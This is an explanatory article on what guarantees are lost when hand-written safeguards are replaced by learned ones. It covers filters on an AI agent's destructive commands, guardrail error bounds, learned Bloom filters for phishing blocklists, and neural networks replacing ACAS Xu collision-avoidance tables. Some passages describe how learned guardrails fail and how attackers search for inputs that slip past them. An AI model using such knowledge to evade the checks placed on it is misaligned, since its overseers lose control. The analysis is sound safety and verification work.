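# What guarantees survive when hand-written safeguards are replaced by learned ones

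## What a hand-written safeguard guarantees and how a replacement is tested

A safeguard is a component that blocks, corrects or scores what another system does. Examples include a spam filter, the permission list on a file server, and the code that marks answers in an online exam. Programmers originally wrote most safeguards as explicit rules, and engineers have since replaced many of those rules, wholly or in part, with models trained on examples. A trained model can handle inputs that no rule-writer foresaw, and it also changes what anyone can guarantee about the safeguard's behaviour.

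Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to run commands on its own, works on a company's servers, and an engineer writes a filter to stop it from destroying data. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on repairing such rules automatically, gives an example. The starting rule flags every destructive operating-system instruction. This includes harmless deletions of temporary files, so the engineer adds an exception for them. The filter still misses deletions that use `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function for removing a whole folder, so the engineer adds a clause flagging any use of that function. The filter now has three short conditions, and anyone who can read them can work out what it will do with a given command.

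Suppose the engineer stops patching the filter and instead trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) on 20,000 old commands that colleagues have labeled harmful or harmless. The old filter was a hand-written safeguard, meaning that its verdicts follow from rules, tables or code that a person can read. The classifier is a learned safeguard, because its verdicts come from a model trained on data. A language model with written instructions to block anything destructive is also a learned safeguard, because people can read the instructions but not the step from the instructions to the verdict.

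Either filter can make two kinds of error. A miss (a false negative) is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and a false alarm (a false positive) is a harmless input that it blocks. For a safeguard that marks answers, the matching errors are wrong acceptance, which is passing a wrong answer, and wrong rejection, which is failing a right one. Counting these errors requires a specification, which states the correct verdict for each input. A guarantee is a statement about a safeguard's behaviour that holds for every input in a stated range, or with a stated probability under stated conditions.

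### From a score to a verdict

A classifier gives each command a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which commands are blocked. Suppose three harmless commands score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmful ones score 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 blocks both harmful commands but also the harmless one at 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 allows all the harmless commands but also the harmful one at 0.5. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because one harmless command scores higher than one harmful command. Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a model that ranks the commands better.

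*ConformalGuard* (2026) uses conformal calibration, a standard way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. A developer scores 999 fresh harmless inputs and blocks a new input only if at most nine of them score as high as it does. If the new input is harmless and comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration cut the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad inputs it caught also fell by 6.3 percentage points.

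A threshold is valid only for the model it was set on. Across the six models in *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), the threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied by more than a factor of three. If an engineer swaps in a new model and keeps the old threshold, the false-alarm rate changes to an unknown value.

### Five properties that readable rules can have

Rules can be "predictable" in several senses, and a learned replacement can lose one kind of predictability while keeping the others.

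One guarantee of a hand-written safeguard is a fixed verdict for every input it covers. A list of banned phrases, for example, settles in advance what will happen to every text that contains one of them. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and they note that a simple machine reading the text once from start to end can enforce such a list exactly. A classifier also returns a verdict on every text, but usually nobody can predict that verdict without running the classifier.

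A rule-writer who can't make a filter exact can often still ensure that it errs in only one direction. A permission list of twelve harmless commands will block thousands of other harmless commands, but it will never let a harmful one through, provided that the twelve really are harmless. Amer and colleagues call a filter with no misses sound and one with no false alarms permissive. An exact filter is both. They prove that, if a language model can produce any string of text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. For example, no algorithm can tell from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever perform a harmful action. Every sound filter for such a policy blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem applies to both hand-written and learned filters, but it doesn't set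 a minimum average error. A filter that errs on infinitely many strings may still err very rarely in practice if those strings seldom come up.

A hand-written safeguard also provides a reason traceable to a rule. When the three-condition filter blocks a command, the engineer can point to the clause responsible. Some learned safeguards write out their reasoning before the verdict, but that reasoning can vary while the verdict stays the same, so it is weaker evidence of the cause than a clause that the program demonstrably executed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one such safeguard by generating its reasoning five times for the same inputs, and only 2.5% of the verdicts on text changed. The paper concludes that the reasoning may be largely after the fact. That doesn't quite follow, since five sound arguments would also reach the same verdict.

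A hand-written safeguard can also be edited with predictable effects. The exception for temporary files changes verdicts on temporary files and on nothing else. Side effects are visible in the rule too. The clause about `shutil.rmtree` also flags the function when it clears out a temporary folder. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested comparable edits on a learned safeguard that takes a written policy as part of its input. The test cut the permitted time for keeping data from 90 days to 30 and left the model unchanged. The output that classes an action as compliant or in violation did not change on any of the six cases that the edit should have affected. The model's other output, a plain safe-or-unsafe label, got those six right but wrongly marked as unsafe six cases of data kept for 14 days, which the policy allowed.

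The last property is that the same input gets the same verdict every time. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and found that an identical setup reproduced the scores to the last bit. But servers vary the setup, because they process requests in batches, pad short texts with filler to a common length, and sometimes round numbers more coarsely to save time. Changing only the padded length altered about 10% of the predicted labels, all of them in models built on the older GPT-2 design, where padding shifts the position assigned to each word. Changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons at full numerical precision, but at reduced precision it moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points. Engineers can recover most of this property by keeping the setup constant, but they gain nothing else, since the classifier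 can still make the same mistake every time.

None of these properties ensures that a rule achieves its purpose. A filter is guaranteed to block every phrase on its list, whether or not blocking those phrases prevents any harm. Rules also have gaps, like the folder-deleting function, and bugs. *Cedar* (2024), which describes a language for writing access rules, gives the example of a rewritten rule that should stop interns from creating lists but also stops them from looking up lists they own. The tools around the rules can have bugs too. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar's developers found and fixed four bugs while proving its policy checker correct.

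### Comparing the old safeguard with the new

Average agreement is easy to confuse with pointwise agreement. Average agreement is the share of test inputs on which the old and new safeguards give the same verdict. Pointwise agreement means they give the same verdict on every input in a stated set. If average agreement is 99.9%, the safeguards disagree on one test input in a thousand, and we can't tell from the figure which inputs those are or how much they matter.

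If the possible inputs are few enough, an engineer can try them all. A table indexed by five readings with 20 levels each has 3.2 million entries, and a computer can run both the hand-written safeguard and its replacement on every one. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lower-case letters.

Formal proof can cover a set of requests too large to list. To compare two sets of Cedar rules, a program builds a logical formula that has a solution exactly when one rule set allows some request that the other refuses. A solver then either produces such a request or proves that none exists. This method finds differences such as the interns' lost permission. Tests compare two policies only over a finite suite of requests, as *AutoCedar* (2026) notes.

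Neural networks, the layered numerical models behind most learned safeguards, are harder to handle this way. Proofs about them usually cover a limited region of inputs, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) relaxes the requirement further, requiring a new network to match an old one only where the old one's confidence exceeds a set level. The deployed network also differs from the one in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines the theoretical network over real numbers, whereas a deployed one rounds at every step, and Kasa and colleagues show that rounding can change a verdict when two classes are nearly tied.

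Most learned safeguards therefore have to be tested on a sample of inputs. Running the old and new safeguards on the same sample shows where they disagree, which separate accuracy figures don't. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers that are right 90% and 91% of the time. They may disagree on only 1% of inputs, if the better one corrects a few errors and changes nothing else, or on as many as 19%, if their errors never coincide. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) singles out negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In a filter, a negative flip on a harmful input means the new model lets through something the old rules stopped.

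McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, uses only the items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. Both methods are right on seven and wrong on four, so those 11 items don't help show which method is better. On the other nine, the new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Pairing also reduces the number of test questions needed. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. However, McNemar's test gives a fix and a new error equal weight, which is a problem for safeguards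 because eight fewer false alarms may not make up for one new miss.

Engineers can also run both safeguards on live inputs, with the old one making the decisions and the new one only logging what it would have decided, which is often called shadow mode. A hospital study in Britain's National Health Service, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used this method and hid the AI's output from radiologists. Shadow mode is useful because live inputs contain things test authors forget. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a hand-written rule for catching repetitive, fabricated text misfired on its first day in shadow mode because about ten legitimate sources repeated the same star-rating field.

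A log of disagreements between the two safeguards doesn't show which one was right. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical software, clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample of cases, with extra cases from near the threshold. Testing a filter in shadow mode also doesn't show whether people will work around it, because they have no reason to until it starts blocking things.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

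If the new filter passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives an upper bound.

Call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and take that as the upper limit:

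(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use when reporting no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. Three hundred tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 29,956 by the exact formula, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 tests. The repetition rule in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, after its developers repaired it, ran in shadow mode for 26 days without firing.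 If each day counts as one test, that record is compatible with a misfire on one day in nine.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent, and tests for AI systems often aren't, because people write a few templates and vary the wording. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Thirty thousand tests without a failure then count as roughly 8,800 independent ones, and the bound loosens to about 1 in 2,900.

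The tests also have to resemble use, and running more of them doesn't make up for a mismatch. A difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two, a test run with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use, since the failures may all lie in a region that the tests hardly touch. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example. A filter based on text similarity raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, which by the rule of three would put the false alarm rate below 1.6%. On harmless replies to requests with new templates and source formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 (8%) for one model and 69 of 192 (36%) for the other.

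Attackers deliberately cause distribution shift by searching for inputs on which the filter fails. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of α × σ × λ on the expected loss per use, where α is the fraction of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the minimum damage each time that happens. The bound holds however small the filter's average error on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand comes from an attacker, who succeeds half the time and does $10,000 of damage with each success, the expected loss is at least $5 per use.

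## Blocklists of web addresses: learned Bloom filters

A blocklist defines the right verdict for every input, since an address should be blocked if it is on the list and allowed if it is not. Engineers can therefore check a replacement against every entry. The usual problem with a long blocklist is the memory it takes. A browser might need to compare each page's address with those of millions of phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords, and asking a server about every page would be slow.

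A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970, summarises the list in a small block of memory. It never misses a listed address, but it sometimes flags an unlisted one. A browser could keep the filter on the device and ask the server only about addresses the filter flags. A false alarm would then cause a short delay, whereas a miss would let the user open a phishing page.

### How a Bloom filter works

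The filter is a row of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. To add an address, a program computes its k hashes and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an address, the program computes its k hashes and reads the bits at those positions. If any of them is 0, the address isn't on the list; otherwise, the filter flags it.

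Suppose there are ten bits and two hash functions. One phishing address hashes to positions 2 and 7 and another to positions 4 and 7, so adding them sets bits 2, 4 and 7 to 1. A harmless address that hashes to 3 and 7 passes, because bit 3 is still 0. A harmless address that hashes to 2 and 4 raises a false alarm, because the first phishing address set bit 2 and the second set bit 4. A listed address can never pass, because adding it set its bits to 1 and nothing sets a bit back to 0.

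The false-alarm rate follows from counting. Adding n addresses sets a bit kn times, each time at a random position. A particular bit escapes one setting with probability 1 − 1/m, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is about e^(−kn/m). The bit is therefore 1 with probability about 1 − e^(−kn/m). An unlisted address raises a false alarm if all k of its bits are 1, so the rate is about

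(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A standard Bloom filter with ten bits per listed address and seven hash functions has a false positive rate of 0.82%. A rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per address, regardless of address length.

Mitzenmacher (2019) explains in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that this rate holds for any set of distinct unlisted addresses chosen without using the hash functions. An engineer can therefore measure the rate on one random sample and rely on it for quite different traffic. However, a popular address that raises a false alarm will do so on every visit, so the rate per visit can be much higher than the rate per distinct address.

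### A classifier with a backup filter

An ordinary Bloom filter ignores what the addresses look like. If phishing addresses share patterns, a small model may be able to learn a pattern in less memory than it takes to store all the addresses that fit it. Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) used this idea to build a learned Bloom filter in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*. They train a classifier to tell listed addresses from harmless ones and choose a threshold. They then put every listed address that scores below the threshold into a small ordinary Bloom filter, the backup. When someone visits a page, the classifier scores the address. If the score reaches the threshold, the system flags the address. Otherwise, the system uses the backup's result.

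The backup is a fallback, an explicit component that makes the decision when engineers know or suspect that the learned one is wrong. In aviation, a lookup table can do the same job behind a neural network. With a blocklist, engineers know exactly which listed addresses the classifier gets wrong, because they can run it on the whole list.

Kraska and colleagues tested the design on 1.7 million phishing addresses from Google's transparency report. They mixed random valid addresses with legitimate ones that resemble phishing pages to serve as harmless examples. The classifier, a small neural network that reads an address one character at a time, took up 0.026 MB. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary filter needed 2.04 MB and the learned one 1.31 MB, which is 36% less. At 0.1%, the saving was only 15%, because the stricter threshold made the classifier miss 76% of the phishing addresses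 instead of 55%.

On its own, the classifier would have let through about 935,000 of the 1.7 million listed addresses, even at the looser threshold. The learned filter saves memory because its backup doesn't have to store the other 45%.

An unlisted address can raise a false alarm in two ways. The classifier flags it with probability F. With probability 1 − F the classifier passes it on, and the backup then flags it with probability B. The total is

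F + (1 − F)B

Kraska and colleagues split the allowed 1% false positive rate equally between the classifier (F) and the backup filter (B). With F = B = 0.5%, the total is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.009975, or just under 1%. The total can never fall below F, because the backup filter cannot clear an address that the classifier has flagged.

### Which guarantees carry over

The no-miss guarantee survives for every listed address because each one either reaches the threshold or is in the backup. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. A useless classifier would only make the backup bigger.

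The argument requires the classifier to give an address the same score every time. Mitzenmacher models the classifier as a fixed mathematical function, which real software only approximates. Suppose a listed address scores just above the threshold when engineers build the filter, and so stays out of the backup, but scores just below it when a user visits the page. The classifier would then pass the address to the backup, which would probably let it through. Kasa and colleagues tested text classifiers whose outputs changed with padding and rounding, which suggests that this could happen. Engineers could guard against it by also storing in the backup the listed addresses that score only slightly above the threshold. They also have to rebuild the backup whenever they change the classifier, because the backup holds only the addresses that the old classifier missed.

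The false-alarm guarantee changes more. Mitzenmacher gives an example with numbers in place of addresses. The list contains 500 random numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, and another 500 scattered between zero and a million. The classifier learns to flag everything between 1,000 and 2,000, which includes about 500 unlisted numbers. If queries are spread evenly over the whole million, about 0.05% of them hit one of those 500. If they are spread over only the first 100,000 numbers, the share is 0.5%. Mitzenmacher prints 0.02% and 0.2%, apparently an arithmetic slip, but the increase is tenfold either way. An ordinary Bloom filter would have the same false-alarm rate for both sets of queries.

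He expects this to matter in security, where the harmless items people look up may well resemble the items on the list. The phishing test supports him. When Kraska and colleagues set the threshold and tested the learned filter using only random addresses as harmless examples, it saved 60% of the memory at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they used only legitimate addresses that resemble phishing pages, it saved 21%. An engineer who set the threshold on random addresses would therefore get more false alarms than planned from users who mostly visit banks and shops.

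The remaining guarantee is statistical. A theorem by Mitzenmacher limits the likely gap between the false-alarm rates on the test addresses and on later queries, provided both are random samples from the same source. With 400,000 addresses in each sample, the chance of a gap above half a percentage point is under 3%. The theorem is of little use once the traffic changes.

### A filter on each side of the classifier

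In *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018), Mitzenmacher proposed putting another ordinary Bloom filter in front of the classifier. This front filter holds the whole list, so it passes every listed address and clears most unlisted ones. The addresses it passes go through the classifier and the backup as before. If the front filter passes a share A of unlisted addresses, the total false-alarm rate is A × (F + (1 − F)B).

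Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of unlisted addresses and misses half the list, and the filters can use ten bits per listed address, not counting the classifier's own memory. If the backup filter gets all ten bits, B is 0.007%, but the total false-alarm rate is 1.007% because nearly all the false alarms come from the classifier. An ordinary filter with the same ten bits has a lower rate, 0.82%. If the front filter gets four of the ten bits and the backup gets the other six, A is 14.6%, B is 0.31%, and the total falls to 0.19%.

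The front filter also limits the harm from a change in traffic, because its false positive rate doesn't depend on what the addresses look like. Even if the classifier flagged every unlisted address it received, the expected overall false positive rate over distinct addresses would be at most 14.6%.

### Changing the list

An engineer can add an address without retraining the classifier. If the classifier already flags the address, the backup needs no change. Otherwise, the engineer adds it to the backup. In the sandwich design, the address also has to go into the front filter. The no-miss guarantee covers the new address immediately. However, each address added to the backup raises the false-alarm rate by more than it would in an ordinary filter, because the backup is smaller.

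Removing an address is harder, for example after the owner of a hacked site has cleaned it up. In an ordinary Bloom filter, an engineer can't set the address's bits back to 0, because other listed addresses may share them. A counting Bloom filter solves this by storing a small counter in place of each bit, so that a removal subtracts one from each of the address's counters. A classifier has no equivalent operation, so if it flags the removed address, it will keep doing so until someone retrains it or adds a separate list of exceptions. Retraining is possible only if someone has kept the original list.

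### Work from 2025 and 2026

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Learned LSM-trees*, compared designs with and without a fallback in a key-value store, a database that looks up records by name. In the design without a fallback, a classifier decided which Bloom filters to skip. Lookups became up to 2.28 times faster, but the store sometimes failed to find records it held. In the other design, each classifier had a backup filter. The store then missed no records, and filter memory fell by 70–80% per level of the store. The saving may not carry over to other data, since the test records were randomly generated.

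Other researchers have worked on memory and speed while keeping the no-miss guarantee. In *Ensemble Learned Bloom Filters*, Lin and Chen (2025) replace one large classifier with several small ones and tune the backup filters to match. Sato and Matsui (2025), in *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection*, alternate small models with Bloom filters to clear most unlisted addresses early. Their design used up to 17% less memory than the most memory-efficient earlier design and cleared unlisted items up to 65 times faster. Even the simpler sandwich took at least 180 times as long to build as an ordinary filter, so Sato and Matsui recommend learned filters for lists that change slowly.

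*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) made a broader comparison, with less favourable results. It tested learned filters on four datasets, two of them lists of malicious web addresses, against two designs that involve no trained model. A stacked filter stores common false alarms in extra layers, and an adaptive filter corrects itself after each false alarm to avoid repeating it. When the queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false alarms than the alternatives. But a learned filter that wrongly flags a popular address keeps flagging it. When a few addresses made up most of the traffic, the learned filters' results varied widely between training runs, and on one of the blocklists their false-alarm rate came close to 50% at worst.

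Retraining the filters after the list changed didn't reliably help. Retrained filters did much better on network-traffic data, but false alarms generally increased on one of the web-address datasets. Learned filters also took up to 10,000 times as long as the other filters to answer a query. Some of that gap may be due to programming languages, since the learned filters ran in Python and the others in C and C++, but Sabale and colleagues found that running the model took up most of the query time.

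Some new designs give up the no-miss guarantee on purpose. *Learning Filters with Certainty* (Banoun, Menasché and Rottenstreich, 2026) combines classifiers with counting Bloom filters and treats high counters as evidence that an item is listed. In a simulated counting filter for 1,000 listed items out of 10,000, with three counters per item, an item whose counters all stood at 1 had a 34% chance of being listed. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it is best to let such items through, but the filter then misses the roughly one in six listed items that have those counters. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag them. The number of misses therefore depends on how bad someone judges a miss to be relative to a false alarm, whereas an ordinary Bloom filter never misses a listed item.

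### Harmful addresses that are not on the list

Neither a plain nor a learned Bloom filter gives any guarantee about a phishing address that isn't on the blocklist. A plain filter flags such an address only by accident, as often as it flags a harmless one. A learned filter may flag it because it resembles listed addresses, which would be useful to the user. But this counts as a false alarm because the address isn't on the list, and a browser that then checks the full list will open the page.

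*CapCover Filter* (Biton, Hahiashvili and colleagues, 2026) extends the no-miss guarantee from the listed items to anything sufficiently similar. The filter works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. It stores regions that together contain every listed item and widens each region by a chosen distance when checking a query, so it flags every query within that distance of a listed item. The filter itself needs no training, and its false alarms come from the extra space inside the regions. Biton and colleagues tested it for speeding up database searches, not on web addresses. For a phishing blocklist, the guarantee would cover a new page only if the embedding placed it within the chosen distance of a listed one.

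## Aircraft collision avoidance: tables replaced by neural networks

A collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and gives an instruction, such as "climb" or "turn left", when one comes too close. It is a safeguard because it corrects the flight path a pilot or autopilot has chosen. Programmers wrote the logic of the older systems by hand. Newer ones look up their instructions in large computer-generated tables. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate those tables, mainly to save memory, as with learned Bloom filters. But a collision avoidance system makes a new decision every second, and each turn it orders changes the situation it faces next.

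### From written rules to calculated tables

The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. In outline, it estimates how many seconds remain before another aircraft comes closest, and tells the pilot to climb or descend if too few are left. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), all large commercial aircraft had to carry it by 2017. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that TCAS II raises many false alarms, which add to pilots' workload.

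Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, issues climb and descend instructions and has become an international standard. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also order turns. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how engineers calculate such tables. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and choose penalties: a large one for a near mid-air collision, and smaller ones for disturbing the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. They also assign probabilities to the ways both aircraft might move in the next second. A computer then fills in a score for every action a in every state s by repeating this calculation until the scores settle:

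score(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (best score in s′)

The sum runs over the states s′ that might follow, and γ is a discount factor that ensures the scores settle.

Suppose a near collision scores −100 and an alert to turn scores −1, with no discounting. In one state, the probability of a near collision is 10% if the aircraft flies on and 1% if it turns. Flying on scores 0.10 × −100 = −10, and turning scores −1 + 0.01 × −100 = −2, so the system alerts the pilot to turn. When the aircraft are farther apart, the probabilities might be 0.5% and 0.1%. Flying on then scores −0.5 and turning scores −1.1, so the system gives no alert.

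The ACAS Xu table for turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous instruction. It holds scores for five instructions, called advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is necessary, and the other four are weak and strong turns to the left and right.

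Nobody wrote the table's entries by hand, but anyone with the table can look up the advisory at any grid point, so it completely specifies what a replacement should do at those points. It is less useful as an explanation. An engineer can see that a strong left turn had the highest score, but the reason is a sum over many possible futures rather than a written rule. The table is also only as good as the penalties and probabilities used to compute it.

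### Forty-five small networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes compressing a prototype ACAS Xu table. Engineers had already thinned out the table by a factor of 180, but it still took up over 2 GB, with five scores at each of 120 million grid points. Older certified aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A 2.4 MB neural network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02% of grid points, compared with more than 6% for decision trees of up to 100 MB.

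The table's best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error by the network can swap them. With the usual squared-error penalty, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised it more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high, which raised the share to 90–94%.

The single large network was 50 times slower than the table, so its designers split the job among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together, the smaller networks needed about as much memory as the single network and ran slightly faster than the table.

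In simulation, the first set of 45 networks led to a quarter more near collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues found two causes. One was a penalty in the table that discouraged the system from ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty began abruptly at the edge of a region, but the networks made the change gradual. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back to the networks' scores.

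The other cause was the tuning that engineers do on the finished table. They add small penalties to some scores, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The same penalties had less effect on the networks, because the special training had widened the gap between the best score and the rest. The researchers had to retrain the networks on the tuned table's advisories.

After both repairs, the networks and the table did about equally well over ten million simulated encounters. The rate of near collisions was 1.472 per 10,000 with the table and 1.451 with the networks. Reversals of an earlier turn rose from 2.7% to 3.1%. Julian and colleagues describe two encounters in which the networks avoided a near collision that happened with the table, but the overall rates don't show how many near collisions happened only with the networks.

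### Proving properties of a single output

Simulations cover only the encounters that someone runs. Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to find proofs that cover every input in a stated range, including values between the grid points.

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. But each network has 300 units, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex avoids trying them all by first solving the linear part without the positive-or-zero rule, then adjusting the units that break the rule. It treats a unit's two cases separately only after adjusting that unit five times. Often, it had to split only about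 10% of the units this way. If no input in any case leads to a forbidden output, the property holds throughout the range.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two require that the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires that one network output a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and it held too. Their verification program ran out of time on a property about strong turns at large vertical separation. It also found a violation of a property about what should follow a weak left turn. At the input that caused the violation, the network disagreed with the table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

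Katz and colleagues say these proofs are not fully guaranteed, because Reluplex rounds numbers in its own arithmetic. The proofs are also narrow. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks because each concerns one output at one moment. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of turns that each look reasonable.

### Tracing backwards from collisions

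Checking for collisions requires closed-loop analysis, which models how the aircraft move after each advisory. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) made the task as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collision. They divided all the states in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million small regions. For each region they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last turn. They then rounded those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on each rounded state. If a network would have ordered a different turn, they dropped that route to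 the collision as impossible. Otherwise they went back another second. If every route is eventually dropped, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If a route reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system isn't yet active, it describes a possible collision from start to finish. They replayed each such route on the original networks without rounding, and used a finer grid if the collision didn't happen.

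They found real collisions within a minute. In one, the protected aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. The two aircraft start at the same height, 61,462 feet apart. Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight on. For the first seven seconds, the networks output "clear of conflict". They then output a weak right turn for 47 seconds, which takes the protected aircraft back towards the intruder's path, followed by some stronger right turns. A minute after the start, the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

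Another collision involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random testing can miss such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but 0.07 when one was climbing or descending towards the other's height. If collisions occur independently, about 93% of batches of the second kind would contain none. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions would put the collision rate below two in a million. That bound is correct for random encounters, but it doesn't rule out the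 collisions that Bak and Tran found by searching.

The method can also prove safety over a narrower range of speeds. When the protected aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method ruled out every route to a collision in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another case in which the original networks allowed a collision.

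Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved their simplified systems safe by working forwards, with limits on how sharply each aircraft could turn or accelerate. When they loosened those limits, they could no longer rule out a collision. Their method allows for pilot delay and sensor error, but they kept both aircraft at fixed speeds in their system for turns.

Bak and Tran didn't test the original table on the same encounters, so we can't tell whether the collisions came from compression or from the table itself. Outsiders would have found this hard to check. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the networks' developers said they couldn't release the training data for regulatory reasons.

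### How average agreement hides the dangerous errors

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, April 2026) directly compares neural networks with ACAS Xu tables. It tests five networks, each against the table for a different previous advisory. The networks matched the tables at 92–99% of the points where the correct table entry is "clear of conflict", but at only 57–70% of the points where the entry is a turn.

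To see what this does to an average, suppose that 95% of the grid points need no manoeuvre, and that a network agrees with the table on 98% of those and on 60% of the rest. Its average agreement is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

A network that is right 96.1% of the time on both turns and clear-of-conflict points has the same average, but it gets 39 in 1,000 turns wrong instead of 400. A network that always answers "clear of conflict" scores 95% and never prevents a collision. The average also depends on how many points in the grid need no manoeuvre. If 99% need none, the first network's average rises to 97.6%, although it handles turns no better. If only 70% need none, its average falls to 86.6%.

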